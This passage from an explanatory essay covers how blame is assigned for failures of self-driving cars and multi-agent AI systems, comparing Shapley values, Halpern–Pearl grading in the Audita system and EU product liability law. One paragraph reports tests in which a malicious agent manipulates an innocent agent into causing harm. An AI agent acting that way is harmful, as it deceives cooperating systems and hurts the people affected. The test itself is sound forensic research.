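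These are good reasons for the method of division, but they don't support 250 over 390. The better argument for that choice is the plan to put the specifications and the rule into the contract, because the parties then have to agree before anyone knows which number will favor whom. A threshold with a physical meaning, such as what the actuators can bear, is also easier to defend than an arbitrary one.

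A contract of this kind does not cover a crash in which every part met its specification, because there is no faulty part to replace and so no supplier gets a share of the responsibility. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws by the manufacturer to future work, although such flaws were central to the Tempe crash.

The liability measure is related to a definition of harm that makes its standard of comparison explicit. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an event as harming someone, roughly, if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. In one example, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, is entitled to 10 seconds' warning, so the car doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob can claim he was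 harmed if the default is that he is uninjured, but not if it is the collision that the car avoided. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default and regard this as an advantage, because it shows what the dispute is about.

### Comparison with Shapley values

The usual method for dividing a joint cost in game theory is the Shapley value. Applied to a failure, it considers every order in which the components could be repaired one at a time, and in each order it credits the component whose repair removes the failure. A component's share is its average credit over all orders. In the braking example with a threshold of 250, the failure disappears once any two of the speedometer, the radar and the coefficient have been repaired. Each of the three is equally likely to be the second one repaired, so each gets 1/3 and the final calculation gets 0. The credit can also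 reflect how much each repair reduces the failure, which may give different shares. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, which is the main reason to want a method that needs less computation.

Aryan and colleagues compared the two methods on random linear systems with 5 to 14 components. For each system, they randomly generated a specification, a different implementation and a failure condition, then used a solver to find a context in which the implementation failed but the specification did not. They did this 1,000 times for each number of components and each value of k from 1 to 3. To compare two allocations, they summed the absolute differences between the shares, which gives a number from 0 to 2.

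In at least three quarters of the cases in every group the difference was 0. Their table reports the proportion of cases in which it was more than 0.4:

| Components | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 18.3% | 6.2% |
| 14 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The proportions in the table show how often the two methods disagreed by more than a chosen amount. Aryan and colleagues call them "p-values" and conclude from the low ones that the methods do not differ significantly. But a p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some hypothesis is true, and the table involves no significance test. A difference of 0.4 is also large, because it moves a fifth of the bill from some suppliers to others, as when one method divides it 50–50 and the other 70–30. With 14 components and k = 3, this happened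 in about 7 percent of the failures.

The methods still agree most of the time, and the new one is much faster for larger systems. It is unclear how far these results apply to cars. Random linear equations only loosely resemble a braking system, and the many exact matches may come from failures with a single cause, for which any sensible method gives the same answer. Agreement with the Shapley value also doesn't make an allocation correct, because that value depends on the same threshold and specifications.

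### Grades that don't sum to one

When several software agents or robots work together, one may plan a task, others carry it out and another check the result. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for investigating failures of such groups, and it grades the agents without dividing anything among them. Each agent signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After a failure it discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for causes under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition and gives each the grade

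1 / (number of events in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

An agent's grade is the highest grade that any of its messages receives. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, the cause is the pair, and each sender gets 1/2. In the crash with three failed sensors, any two of them form a cause, so each sensor also gets 1/2. Three separate but-for causes, like those in Tempe, would each get 1, for a sum of 3, whereas the method of Aryan and colleagues would give each a third. The grades measure how close each agent came to deciding the outcome alone and are not percentage shares of a total.

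Audita also reports separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. It can therefore identify an agent that broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or one that caused the harm while following every rule. Du and Chen tested the second case with attacks in which a malicious agent made an innocent one a genuine cause. In all 600 simulated incidents, the innocent agent's causal grade rose to 1, but the system never classified it as culpable.

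Findings of culpability then depend heavily on which duties someone has registered. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. They conclude that every verdict must be reported with the standard used to reach it, and they offer these verdicts as an input for courts and insurers, not as an apportionment of legal liability.

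In tests on groups of language models solving math problems, Audita's grades differed from the reference answers by 0.159 on average, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. The reference answers combined Chockler and Halpern's degrees with duties, a standard that Shapley values are not meant to meet. Even so, with the weakest language model, Shapley values were closer to the reference answers than Audita's grades were, differing by 0.041 compared with 0.111. The tests with robots took place entirely in simulation. For exact grading, investigators must also be able to rerun the incident, and the computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause.

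### What the law adds to causation

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that people who find someone causally responsible do not automatically blame them or hold them legally responsible. A negligence claim requires a duty of care and a breach of it, as well as causation and damage. A claim over a defective product generally requires proof of the defect, but not proof that the manufacturer was careless. A supplier whose non-defective part was a but-for cause of a crash may therefore owe no damages.

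Courts may also award a victim the same amount whether the harm had one cause or several. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, which gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American tort law, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

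The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies the same principle to defective products, which now expressly include software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable for defective components it built in, and the component's maker is liable too. A product isn't defective solely because a better one appeared later. If a simulation like Uber's shows that newer software would have avoided the crash, that could help establish a cause, but it isn't enough to prove that the old software was defective.

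The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but once a defect is established, courts must presume the causal link if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that claimants need not prove the link again if similar cases have shown that such defects typically cause such harm. A type claim then takes the place of a finding of actual causation until someone rebuts the presumption. Suppose a court has established that a car's software often misses people in wheelchairs, and the car has hit someone in a wheelchair. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the software missed them. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance with a log showing that the wheelchair rolled into the road too close for any car to stop.

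A second presumption helps claimants when the technology is complex. If the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove even with the disclosed evidence, the claimant need only show that it is likely. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the defect, so withholding an unfavorable log is risky. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

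The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to update their national laws to comply. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. Two identical cars that reach the market a week apart can therefore fall under different rules of proof.

Under the European Union's rules, the mistake of a third party, such as an inattentive driver, does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured pedestrian, though the pedestrian's own fault may. Numerical shares of responsibility become useful only afterward, when a manufacturer that has paid tries to recover part of the money from its suppliers. National law governs this recovery, and a contract with a formula like that of Aryan and colleagues could help to settle it but cannot reduce the victim's compensation. A component maker is not liable if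 it proves that the car's design or the car manufacturer's instructions caused the defect, which protects a supplier that built a radar exactly as instructed.
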